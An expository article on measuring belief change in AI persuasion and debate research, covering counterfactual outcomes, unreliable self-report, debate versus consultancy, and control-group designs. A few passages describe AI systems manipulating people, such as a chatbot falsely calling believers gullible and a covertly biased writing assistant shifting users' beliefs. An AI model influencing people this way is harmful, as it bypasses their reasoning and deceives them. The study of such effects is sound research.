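# Measuring belief change in AI persuasion and debate studies without relying on self-report

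## What it means to measure a change of belief

Researchers who study AI persuasion want to know whether talking with an AI system changes what people believe, and by how much. In a simple case, a participant reads a claim that a tax cut raised employment and rates its truth at 80 out of 100. After talking with a chatbot that argues against the claim, the participant rates it at 60. What can researchers conclude from the 20-point drop?

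When a participant's confidence rating falls by 20 points after a conversation with a chatbot, the chatbot's arguments may have caused all, some or none of the drop. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, because they have thought a little more in between or because hardly anyone holds a belief that is precise to the point on a scale. The participant may also have guessed that the researchers hoped for a lower number and supplied one, which researchers call a demand effect. Even if the chatbot's arguments account for all 20 points, researchers cannot tell from the two ratings whether the participant moved towards the truth, or whether the chatbot relied on evidence or on a trick.

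### Three things a person can report

The participant could give a belief rating, like the 80 and the 60, which reports how true the claim seems now. The participant could also give a self-report of change, which is an account of whether, how far or why the belief changed, such as "I was fairly sure before, and now I'm less sure" or "It showed me figures I hadn't seen." Finally, the participant could express endorsement, which means accepting, on reflection, the way the belief changed, as in "I'm glad it showed me those figures."

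Pollsters regularly mix up questions about the level of an attitude ("How strongly do you support this policy?") with questions about change ("Does this information make you more or less supportive?"). Graham and Coppock (2021) separate the two in *Asking About Attitude Change*. The change question is harder because it requires people to work out their opinion, work out what it would have been without the information, and compare the two.

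Persuasion researchers mostly avoid asking participants how much their beliefs changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of evidence on AI risks, studies generally record people's self-reported agreement with a statement before and after they read AI-generated text or talk with a model. The researchers then calculate the difference, so participants don't have to remember their earlier rating. This helps because people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were.

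Pre/post measurement still relies on self-report, because participants rate their own belief both times. They no longer have to report how much they changed, so measuring belief change "without self-report" is a matter of degree. A participant who gives a rating out of politeness distorts the result, just as one who misremembers their earlier belief distorts a self-report of change.

### The rating that nobody observes

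To say that the conversation lowered the participant's rating is to compare what happened with something that did not happen. Graham and Coppock set this out with potential outcomes, a standard way of defining causes in the social sciences. Let Y(1) be the belief a person would report with the conversation, and Y(0) the belief the same person would report at the same moment without it. The treatment effect for that person is

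τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

Here Y(1) is 60. Nobody knows Y(0), because the conversation took place. The earlier rating of 80 is tempting as a stand-in, but it comes from an earlier moment, and the drop that the researcher sees has two parts:

60 − 80 = [60 − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − 80]

The first bracket is the effect of the conversation, and the second is the change that would have happened without it. If the participant would have said 80 again, the conversation lowered the rating by 20 points. If the participant would have reconsidered alone and said 72, the conversation lowered the rating by 12. If the participant would have dropped to 55 without the conversation, it raised the rating by 5, even though the rating fell overall.

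Researchers can sometimes fill in the missing outcome with confidence. In Graham and Coppock's example, a skydiver lands safely with a parachute, and no one needs an experiment to know what would have happened without it. Researchers can rarely be this confident about beliefs. They can ask participants to imagine what they would have said otherwise, but this measures participants' beliefs about the effect, which may be wrong.

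Researchers can estimate an average effect instead of an individual one by randomly assigning some people to the conversation and others to a control group. The control group's average rating estimates the average Y(0), and the difference between the two groups' average ratings is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect.

An experiment of this kind can show that conversations with the chatbot lower belief in the claim on average, but not that they did so for any particular participant. An average drop of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that a quarter of the participants moved by 20 and the rest didn't move. An average change of zero could result from large movements in opposite directions.

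Another problem with the definition is that Y is a reported belief. If the conversation itself makes people want to please the researchers, their politeness changes Y(1), and the effect estimated by comparison with the control group includes that change.

### Persuasion studies, debate and consultancy

In an AI persuasion study, researchers have participants read text from a language model or talk with one, usually after instructing the model to argue for a position. The stronger designs compare these participants with a control group, whose members might chat with a model about something unrelated. The studies in a table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have between 108 and 76,977 participants and cover topics from policy issues to trivia. In the trivia experiment, people's beliefs about the correct answer moved by 17 percentage points after they talked with AI systems and by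 9 after they talked with other people. Another experiment in the table counts participants' errors and includes no belief rating, so the effects shouldn't be ranked against each other. Most of these studies report how far people moved, which doesn't establish whether the change was good.

Debate grew out of a different problem, which is how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe three kinds of task that people might train AI systems to do. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot do others themselves but can recognise good performance, such as a robot's backflip. In the third kind, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person checking it to find. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the search for flaws to a second AI system that gains by finding them. Both systems answer a question,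 then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' explicit claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge leans back towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who gave a belief rating after each turn would swing back and forth, perhaps confidently each time. For that reason, the debate ends when one debater thinks no further statement would change the judge's mind and resigns,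 rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

There is also a theoretical argument that a weak checker could in principle oversee very strong debaters. It borrows from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A checking procedure H takes the place of the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question q. If one adviser offers evidence x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H accepts q and x". These make up the class NP. If an opponent may answer with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfectly played debate can answer every question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP. Irving and colleagues present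 this only as an analogy, and it is not evidence about whether human judges follow an argument as reliably as H does.

Comparing debate with consultancy shows whether having an opponent helps. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the judge a single adviser, the consultant, whom they assigned the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. The judge could question the consultant and chose when to stop. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy could hold as much argument as a round of debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people score a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. If the people scoring cannot tell true answers from false ones, this teaches the model to sound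 truthful.

Some researchers don't assign positions to the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes its own answer and a critic decides whether to agree with it.

The judge, either a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters, decides which answer is right at the end of the debate. The test is informative only if the judge knows less than the debaters. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a science-fiction story of which the judge could see only short quotations. Judges stated a probability for each of two answers before the debate and again on each of their turns, and their last probabilities served as the verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead recruited people without expertise in the scientific and technological topics under debate.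 These judges picked one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate.

In both cases the judge's verdict is a belief rating for which the researchers hold an answer key, but the judges' starting points differ. Judges of the science-fiction debates had almost no information beforehand and began between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so they were forming a view rather than changing one. Carro and colleagues set out to have about half of their judges start from a false general belief about the topic. Those judges had a view to give up, which makes their situation much closer to that of the participant who began at 80.

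### Whether the person accepts how it happened

Suppose two participants both lower their rating of a claim from 80 to 60. The chatbot showed the first participant employment figures that contradicted the claim. It told the second, falsely, that only gullible people still believed it. Their ratings match, so comparing them with a control group would not distinguish the two changes. If the claim is false, both changes would be scored as improvements against an answer key. Yet many people would say that the chatbot persuaded the first participant and manipulated the second.

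Definitions of manipulation are meant to capture that difference. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while harmful manipulation bypasses or weakens their capacity to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. One conversation can contain both rational persuasion and manipulation. The distinction depends on how the arguments affected the person's reasoning, which a rating from 0 to 100 does not measure.

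One proposal is to call a change of mind persuasion if the person would accept, on reflection, how it happened, and manipulation if they would reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to this when it describes rational persuasion as honest and rational argument that leads people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs", though it adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation. But accepting a new belief is a weaker condition than accepting how one came to hold it. The participant who heard the remark about gullible people may be content with 60 until they learn that the remark was made up.

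The idea has a precursor in philosophical work on autonomy, which asks when a person's values and traits are truly their own. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* holds that a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would cause her to disavow it. The example is a revolutionary whose devotion to the cause exists only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. The condition concerns her attitude to the trait in light of its history, so she need not like the history. Someone can think their upbringing too strict and still accept the character it gave them. Similarly, a participant might dislike a chatbot's flattery and still stand by the 60 because the figures hold up. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes an earlier version of Christman's condition, which requires that the person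 did not resist a desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it.

Anthropic uses a similar rule of thumb. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls influence that the person would probably be upset to learn about "a red flag for manipulation".

Each of these versions depends on whether the person would accept the change if they knew how it came about. A survey can only ask people to judge from what they already know, and they are likely to miss covert influence. In one experiment reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, fewer than 30% of participants noticed that an AI writing assistant was biased, although its suggestions shifted their beliefs by 13 percentage points. When Graham and Coppock checked people's answers to "more or less likely" questions against randomised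 experiments, the answers often got the direction of the effect wrong. A participant who says they accept how the chatbot changed their mind is relying on their own account of what it did, which may be wrong.

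## What people can report about their own changes of mind

Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have checked what people say about their own minds against outside records. They usually change something that affects a person's judgement, measure the effect, and then ask the person about it. People turn out to be poor at naming what influenced them and at remembering what they used to think. They also struggle to say what they would think if they had never heard some piece of information, though this depends heavily on how the question is worded.

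### Naming the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They reviewed experiments in which people did not notice what had influenced them, did not notice that their response had changed, or noticed both but did not connect them. In one of their own studies, passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

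Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer "why" questions by inference. A shopper knows that people usually choose stockings for their knit or feel, and so mentions the knit. Someone who had never met the shopper could have guessed the same answer. Such reports are often right because the plausible cause is frequently the real one. A participant who credits a chatbot's employment figures for a change of mind may be correct, but might have given the same answer if the chatbot's confident tone had been the cause. The same doubt applies to the reasons people give for abandoning a conspiracy theory after talking with a chatbot.

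Critics have objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report. They also found unsuitable statistical tests in several of the supporting studies, and a reanalysis of one showed clear signs that participants did know what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also relied partly on unpublished data, which they described without any statistics. The critics suggested asking when people have access to the causes of their judgements, instead of whether they have it at all.

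### Remembering an earlier belief

People's reports of what they used to believe are easier to check than their reports of what changed their minds, because researchers can record a belief and later ask people to recall it. Goethals and Reckman ran the classic experiment of this kind in 1973. According to *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), high-school students gave their views on bussing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. They then joined small discussion groups of people who agreed with them, plus one person working for the researchers who argued strongly for the other side. The students tended to move towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their original attitudes, their answers were closer to their new attitudes than to the ones they had first reported.

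Wolfe and Williams tested whether this also happens with beliefs about what is true, as opposed to views about what would be good. At the start of a semester, psychology students rated how much they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"), in an online survey full of unrelated questions. The researchers invited back only students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. In the first experiment, 128 students took part 7 to 11 weeks later. In the second, 117 took part after 6 to 10 weeks.

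Each student read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words on the research into spanking, randomly assigned to agree or disagree with the student's earlier belief. After some comprehension tests, the student rated the claim again. The experimenter then took that sheet away and, on a new one, asked for the number the student had given at the beginning of the semester.

Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for half of the students, so in the averages below, 1 always means the most extreme form of the original belief and higher numbers mean a more moderate one.

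| Experiment and text | Initial belief | Belief after reading | Initial belief as recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, text agreed | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| First, text disagreed | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Second, text agreed | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
| Second, text disagreed | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing text moved by 1.79 points, but their recollections implied a change of only 0.44 (the difference between 4.02 and 3.58). The second experiment's results were almost the same, with an actual change of 1.74 points and a recalled change of 0.44. Taken at face value, these results mean that students recalled only about a quarter of the change in their views.

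That figure probably overestimates how much of the text's influence students failed to notice. The researchers selected students with extreme answers, which tend to be milder the second time regardless of what happens in between. Even students who read a text they agreed with drifted towards the middle, in both their beliefs and their recollections. After subtracting that drift, the opposing text changed beliefs by 1.37 points and recollections by 0.93 in the first experiment, and by 1.42 and 0.88 in the second. Recollections therefore shifted roughly two-thirds as much as beliefs, and students relying on memory would have noticed a little over a third of the change the text caused.

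Wolfe and Williams also give effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. For the change in belief among students who read an opposing text, it was 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second. For the extra distortion of memory that came with an opposing text, it was 0.09 and 0.08. A few of the printed statistics on recollection repeat values from the analysis of belief change, apparently by mistake, so the averages are more reliable.

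Students who were better at recognising sentences from the text, or at listing its evidence, were no more accurate about their former beliefs. Wolfe and Williams suggest that people reconstruct an old belief from whatever comes to mind most easily, which after reading is the new belief. They also consider the psychologist Michael Ross's 1989 theory that people start from their present attitude and ask whether it is likely to have changed. Since they usually assume that it hasn't, they report something close to what they think now.

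The students may also have remembered their old belief but wanted to look consistent with the current belief they had just stated. Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, a student research project with Wolfe and Williams, using the claim that television violence causes real violence. Some participants gave their current belief first, and others recalled their old one first. Recalling the old belief first didn't make recollections more accurate. They were off by 1.98 points on average, against 1.47 when the current belief came first, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In both groups, the current belief predicted the recollection better than the original belief did.

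Some of this error came from people forgetting what they had put on a survey weeks earlier, rather than from persuasion. Hessler and colleagues also asked about three topics that the text never mentioned, and recollections of those were off by between 0.68 and 0.90 points.

In a third group in the same experiment, an experimenter sat down with participants and read out their original rating before they gave their current belief. They reported 1.72 points of change, compared with 2.51 and 2.73 in the other two groups. They may have wanted to appear consistent in front of the experimenter, or they may have treated the old rating as information. Either way, a researcher who shows people their first rating before asking for the second is likely to find less persuasion.

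In studies of attitude polarisation, many people who read arguments on both sides of a controversy say afterwards that their original view has grown stronger. Bad memory for their old attitudes may have created this finding. Wolfe and Williams point out that polarisation appears mostly when researchers ask people how their attitudes changed, and tends not to appear when researchers compare ratings taken before and after.

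### Asking whether a belief changed

Pollsters usually can't interview people before an unexpected event, so they ask afterwards how it changed their views. In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine per cent said "more likely". Among evangelical Christians, more people said "more likely" than "less likely".

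Graham and Coppock think that most voters who said the allegations made them more likely to support Moore were answering a different question, which they call response substitution. Someone who liked a restaurant's service but hated its food may rate the service as terrible because they want to complain about the food. Similarly, a voter who intends to stick with Moore ticks "more likely" because there is no box for "I support him anyway".

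If this is right, people should report less change once they have had a chance to state their opinion. Graham and Coppock randomly assigned some respondents to say how much they supported a politician or policy before answering the "more or less" question. This reduced the share who reported any change by about 10 percentage points. The reduction was 13.5 points among Democrats and 7.9 among Republicans, according to the paper's later *Errata*. It was about 2 points among independents, who presumably had less partisan loyalty to express.

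In Graham and Coppock's alternative, the counterfactual format, respondents answer two questions. They first report their current attitude, knowing the information. They then imagine that they didn't know it and answer again. In the notation used earlier, they report Y(1) and guess Y(0), and the difference is the estimated effect.

To check the guesses, Graham and Coppock chose information that most respondents hadn't come across and randomly withheld it from some of them. They then used the two groups' first answers as a benchmark for both kinds of question.

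Asking people directly whether they changed their minds can give the opposite result from an experiment, as in the case of Tony Cornish, a Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, the accusation cut Republicans' support by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale and changed Democrats' support by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, probably because Democrats had little support to withdraw. The counterfactual questions gave a drop of 0.49 among Democrats and 1.07 among Republicans, so they correctly showed that Republicans moved more but captured only about half of the Republican effect.

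Graham and Coppock had 20 such comparisons, covering ten pieces of information and two parties. Answers to the "more or less" question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of them, and answers to the counterfactual questions did so in 3. The paper originally discounted all three of the counterfactual errors on the grounds that neither estimate differed detectably from zero. *Errata* corrects this to two. The exception is the Democrats who judged Cornish, whose counterfactual answers implied a detectable drop (95% interval from −0.71 to −0.27) when the experiment showed no sign of one.

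Twelve of the 20 signs were wrong, and the safest reading is that answers to the "more or less likely" questions carried about as much information on direction as a coin toss. Eight of the ten pieces of information come from a single survey of 417 people, so the experimental benchmarks are imprecise, and where the true effect is close to zero, its estimated direction is largely luck. For the 2017 tax cuts, for example, the experiment found small and statistically insignificant effects in both parties, while Democrats overwhelmingly said that reading the law's provisions had put them off and Republicans said the opposite. The serious error there is that respondents reported a large effect the experiment didn't find, which a count of wrong signs doesn't capture.

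The counterfactual questions did clearly better but still weren't accurate. Their estimate of the average effect differed significantly from the experimental estimate in 6 of the 20 comparisons. Because the samples were small, the lack of a significant difference in the other 14 doesn't prove that people guessed correctly.

The two formats gave conflicting results again after Donald Trump's federal indictment in June 2023 for allegedly mishandling classified documents. In *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 5,011 Americans one format or the other. Among Republican primary voters asked how the indictment had changed their likelihood of voting for Trump in the primary, 43% said they were more likely to and 16% said less likely. Those given the counterfactual format reported a 64.1% chance of voting for him and guessed it would have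 been 65.7% had they not known of the indictment, which implies that the news lowered their support by 1.6 points. Barari and colleagues had no experiment to show which format was right, because more than 90% of the public had already heard the news.

### When a verdict interrupted a survey

A YouGov survey provided a better check because it was under way when, on 30 May 2024, a New York jury convicted Trump of falsifying business records. YouGov was interviewing a panel of about 6,000 Americans every four weeks, and the verdict came during one of the eight waves, after about 38% of that wave's respondents had answered. Among people who had backed Trump in the previous wave, researchers compared those who answered before the verdict with those who answered after it. Support was 1.5 percentage points higher in the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

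When asked directly about the change, some 60% of these supporters said the verdict made them much more likely to vote for Trump. Read literally, and combined with how people in each category planned to vote, their answers imply that the conviction gained him about 6 points. The counterfactual questions produced an error in the other direction. A month before the verdict, the survey had asked people how they would vote if the jury found Trump guilty and if it found him not guilty. About one in ten of his supporters said they would leave him over a conviction, which implies a loss of 8 to 10 points.

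Some of this disagreement could be legitimate, since the methods don't estimate quite the same thing. Before the verdict, people already had expectations about it. Suppose a voter thinks conviction has probability p, and that their support beforehand is a weighted average of what it would be after each verdict:

Y(before) = p × Y(guilty) + (1 − p) × Y(not guilty)

If nothing else changes in the meantime, a comparison of support before and after a conviction gives

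Y(guilty) − Y(before) = (1 − p) × [Y(guilty) − Y(not guilty)]

The counterfactual questions are about the bracketed term on the right. A voter who was already 60% sure of a conviction would show only 40% of that effect when the verdict arrived. A panel could therefore show a loss of 4 points where accurate counterfactual answers gave a loss of 10.

Prior expectations of a conviction don't explain why the predictions failed in this case. Supporters who hadn't expected a conviction should have shown nearly the whole effect, but their support didn't change either. Nor did support change among the one in ten who had said they would drop Trump if he were convicted. For their predictions to be right, support in that group would have had to fall from about 66% to zero, but the gap between them and Trump's other supporters stayed the same after the verdict. They had also been less steady supporters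 in earlier survey waves. "I'd drop him if he were convicted" seems to have meant something like "I'm not that keen on him". This looks a lot like response substitution, which the question was supposed to prevent.

The panel covers only one event, and most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before it. The counterfactual question also asked for a forecast, which may be harder than saying what you would have thought without information you have just read. People could do better on topics where they have less to express. Still, the panel's results are a reason not to use the counterfactual format in place of a control group.

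AI advice also seems to influence people's guesses about what they would have thought without it. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed participants an argument written by ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants' judgements tended to follow the advice, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it, and the judgements they said they would have made on their own also leaned towards the side they had read. A researcher who subtracted those guesses from the final judgements would have missed much of the effect.

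### Defending an answer one never gave

In all of these tasks, people have to reconstruct a cause, an old belief, or what they would have thought without the verdict. Recognising an answer they gave a few minutes ago should be easier.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet nobody was running an experimental programme to continue it. They had already developed a technique for doing so, called choice blindness. In the original version, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes presented the other face as their choice. Participants often failed to notice and then explained why they preferred the face they had turned down.

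*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) applied the technique to political opinions in Sweden. In the first experiment, 140 people used a tablet to rate 12 policy proposals from 0 to 100. One proposal was to move responsibility for schools from local authorities back to the state. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant, but the software had moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale, so that a supporter of a proposal now appeared to oppose it. Half of the participants only had to state the position shown on the screen, while the other half also had to explain it. All participants could press a button to change an answer that looked wrong.

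Participants let 52% of the altered answers stand in the first experiment and 50% in a second experiment with 232 people. They were less likely to object when they had been unsure of the original answer, and those who scored higher on a short test of analytical thinking caught more alterations.

The false answers then affected what people thought, or at least what they reported. Participants rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. In the first experiment, ratings of the altered proposals initially moved about 13 points further towards the false answer than ratings of the unaltered ones did, and about 5 points of that difference remained a week later. In the second experiment, the difference was about 12 points at first and 7 after a week. Because the software picked at random which answers to alter, these differences are a fair estimate of the false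 answers' effect.

The shifts look much larger for the proposals where people accepted the alteration. In the first experiment, 73% of the later ratings of those proposals were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer, and 41% still were a week later. But people accepted more alterations where their opinions were weak, which may explain part of the larger shift.

Strandberg and colleagues report that explaining a false answer deepened the change. Across both experiments, when participants accepted an altered answer, their ratings moved about 10 points further if they had argued for the position than if they had only stated it. But participants who had to explain themselves caught more of the alterations, 53% against 44% in the first experiment, so those who still accepted one may have been an unusual group. When Strandberg and colleagues counted every altered answer,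 accepted or not, explaining added only about 3 points, and they could not distinguish the effect from zero in either experiment. Among people who accepted the false answer, the length of the explanation made no difference.

Even so, the result is a reason to collect the belief rating before asking participants why they changed their minds. If explaining the change can strengthen the new belief, then asking for an explanation is part of the treatment and can affect any rating collected afterwards.

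### In defence of introspection

Some psychologists think people know more about their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data, especially when researchers combine them with other evidence. Their case is strongest for concurrent reports, in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a problem. People thinking aloud can report what they are attending to, whereas people asked afterwards why they made a decision have to remember it and then produce a theory of what caused it.

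If a participant thinking aloud during a conversation with a chatbot says "I didn't know that about the employment figures," that is decent evidence that the figures were new to them and that they noticed. It doesn't show how much the figures changed their belief, and thinking aloud might change how they weigh the argument.

In 2013, Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice blindness experiment with faces, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. People who miss the swap in the ordinary version can therefore access the information they need to notice it, but the result suggests that they rarely retrieve it unprompted. Researchers can't provide a skilled interviewer for every respondent in a survey of thousands.

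In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Newell and Shanks argued that researchers often declare an influence unconscious after a weak test of awareness. A good test covers the information that drove the decision, is given before people forget it, and is sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge.

By that standard, several of these experiments show less about self-knowledge than they seem to. Wolfe and Williams asked students to reproduce a number from two months earlier. A student might have thought "this is changing my mind" while reading and still been unable to reproduce the number. With the "more or less likely" question, the problem is that many respondents aren't trying to answer it. A voter who says a scandal made them like a candidate more may know that it didn't.

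For measuring persuasion, though, it hardly matters whether the person or the question is at fault, because the researcher gets the same wrong number either way. The size of the error depends on what people are asked to report. Reports of current beliefs are fairly steady. In Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment, ratings of unaltered proposals drifted by an average of only about 2 points out of 100 over a week, although roughly one in eight crossed the midpoint. In Wolfe and Williams's experiments, people's memories of their past beliefs understated the change by between three-fifths and three-quarters. Answers to direct questions about change are even less reliable, because they can be wrong about the direction as well as the amount. Asking people to imagine not having the information usually gets the direction right in survey experiments, but it was off by about half a point to a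 point on a seven-point scale in the Cornish case, and it failed outright with the Trump verdict.

Reports of what caused a change of mind are the hardest to check. Researchers can show that a particular explanation is false, as in the stockings study, but there is no general error rate for people's explanations, and the rate for stockings may not hold for arguments about tax policy. A participant's explanation of what persuaded them is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by randomly removing the supposed cause from other people's conversations.

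## Ratings before and after, with a randomised control group

Many AI persuasion experiments use a control group and ask participants to rate their views before and after a conversation. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran a fairly typical one on American support for Ukraine. 811 people rated their views on a seven-point scale, from ending all support to doing whatever it takes for Ukraine to win. Walter then randomly assigned each person to one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was instructed to move people towards the middle option of keeping support at its current level, and the other, the control, was instructed to leave their opinions alone. After talking to the chatbot for up to six minutes, participants described their favourite holiday, as a distraction, and then answered the Ukraine question again. Walter estimates that the persuasive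 chatbot reduced polarisation on the issue by about 20 percentage points relative to the control chatbot.

### Turning four averages into one effect

Suppose the treated group's average rating falls from 74 to 60 and the control group's falls from 71 to 66. Comparing only the second ratings gives an effect of 60 − 66 = −6. This estimate is valid because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but it doesn't adjust for the 3 points by which the treated group happened to start higher.

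The difference in average change does:

(60 − 74) − (66 − 71) = −9

The other common estimator is a regression, which predicts each person's second rating from their group and their first rating:

second rating = a + τ × treated + b × first rating + error

Here "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for everyone else, τ is the estimated effect, and b is how strongly first ratings predict second ones. If b is 0.8, a group that starts 3 points higher should finish 2.4 points higher even if the conversation has no effect, so the estimate is −6 − 2.4 = −8.4. Comparing the groups' changes assumes that b is exactly 1.

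All three methods estimate the same average effect, but some are noisier than others. If the ratings are equally spread out both times and the correlation between them is r, the variance of the estimate, relative to using second ratings alone, is 2(1 − r) for the difference in change and 1 − r² for the regression. With a correlation of 0.8, these are 40% and 36%. The standard error, an estimate's typical random error, is the square root of the variance, so the regression reduces it to 60% of its value with second ratings alone. With the regression, a study of 360 people is about as precise as a study of 1,000 that uses only second ratings.

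When first and second ratings correlate at only 0.3, subtracting the first rating from the second raises the variance to 140% of the original, because it adds the noise in the first rating to the noise in the second. Adjusting for the first rating by regression still reduces the variance slightly, to 91%, so regression is the safer default.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran three experiments with separate treatment and control groups on three samples of Americans. Taking a rating before the treatment as well as after it cut the standard error by 31% to 48%.

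### Regression to the mean

Persuasion researchers often recruit people who already believe the claim the chatbot will argue against. Like the students Wolfe and Williams selected for their extreme answers, these people will tend to give ratings closer to the middle the second time, even if the chatbot persuades nobody.

In another invented example, 300 people rate a claim. A third of them have a settled view of 40, a third 60, and a third 80. On any given day, each person's rating is equally likely to be 15 points above or 15 points below their settled view. Researchers keep only the people whose first rating is above 50. This keeps everyone with a settled view of 80, but keeps people with settled views of 40 or 60 only if their first rating was above their settled view.

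The 200 people who remain have an average first rating of 72.5. When they answer again, high and low days are evenly mixed, and the average drops by 7.5 points to 65 without any conversation. Seventy-five people give a lower answer than before, 25 give a higher one and 100 give the same one.

If the researchers randomly split these 200 people into two groups, average ratings in both will fall by about 7.5 points regardless of treatment. If the conversation itself lowers belief by 10 points, the treated group's average will fall by about 17.5, and subtracting the control group's 7.5 leaves the conversation's 10-point effect.

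Walter's second experiment, on immigration, is vulnerable to this problem. It compared an AI chatbot, paid human persuaders and a fixed text, and excluded anyone who started at the midpoint of the scale. All three groups moved roughly 10 percentage points closer to the midpoint. The experiment had no untreated group, so some of that movement may be drift. The comparison between the three methods is more reliable, because drift should affect them equally, and Walter found no significant difference between them.

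Having the AI argue in both directions also helps distinguish persuasion from drift. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Belief rose when it argued for the theory and fell when it argued against it, which drift alone wouldn't produce.

### The debunkbot.com data

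Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) was a randomised experiment in which talking with an AI model lowered belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers also opened a public website, debunkbot.com, where anyone could have a similar conversation, though without a control group. Visitors describe a theory they find compelling, rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100, talk with a model instructed to argue them out of it, and rate their confidence again.

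In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) found that 61% of these visitors were less certain of their theory afterwards, 17% were more certain and 23% gave the same number (figures are rounded).

Some of the 61% of visitors whose ratings fell would have given a lower number anyway, so that figure isn't the chatbot's success rate. The website asks people for a theory they find especially credible, which selects for high ratings much as a cutoff at 50 does. In the invented example, three times as many ratings fell as rose without any persuasion, and on the website the ratio was about 3.6 to 1. The chatbot may well have persuaded many visitors, but the website's data can't show how many. The data also can't show that it backfired on the 17% whose ratings rose, since some ratings drift upwards anyway.

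The 23% whose ratings didn't change are also hard to interpret. The 3% of visitors who gave 50 twice may have been unsure both times, or may have clicked through without touching the slider, which started at 50. Another 9% gave 100 twice, and 6% gave 0 twice. Those who gave 0 twice never believed the theory, so they had no room to become less certain.

The visitors were also unusual. They chose to come, often after seeing news coverage, and 34% opted out of sharing their data. Of those who reported their politics, 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and more visitors reported a doctorate than reported only a high-school diploma. Dollman suspects that some were trolling. The landing page invited people to test their beliefs against an AI, which might have encouraged some visitors to resist changing their minds.

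Dollman describes the data as replicating the original experiment's reduction in certainty. Ratings fell in both, but only the original experiment can separate the effect of the conversation from other causes of a lower second rating.

### Choosing what the control group does

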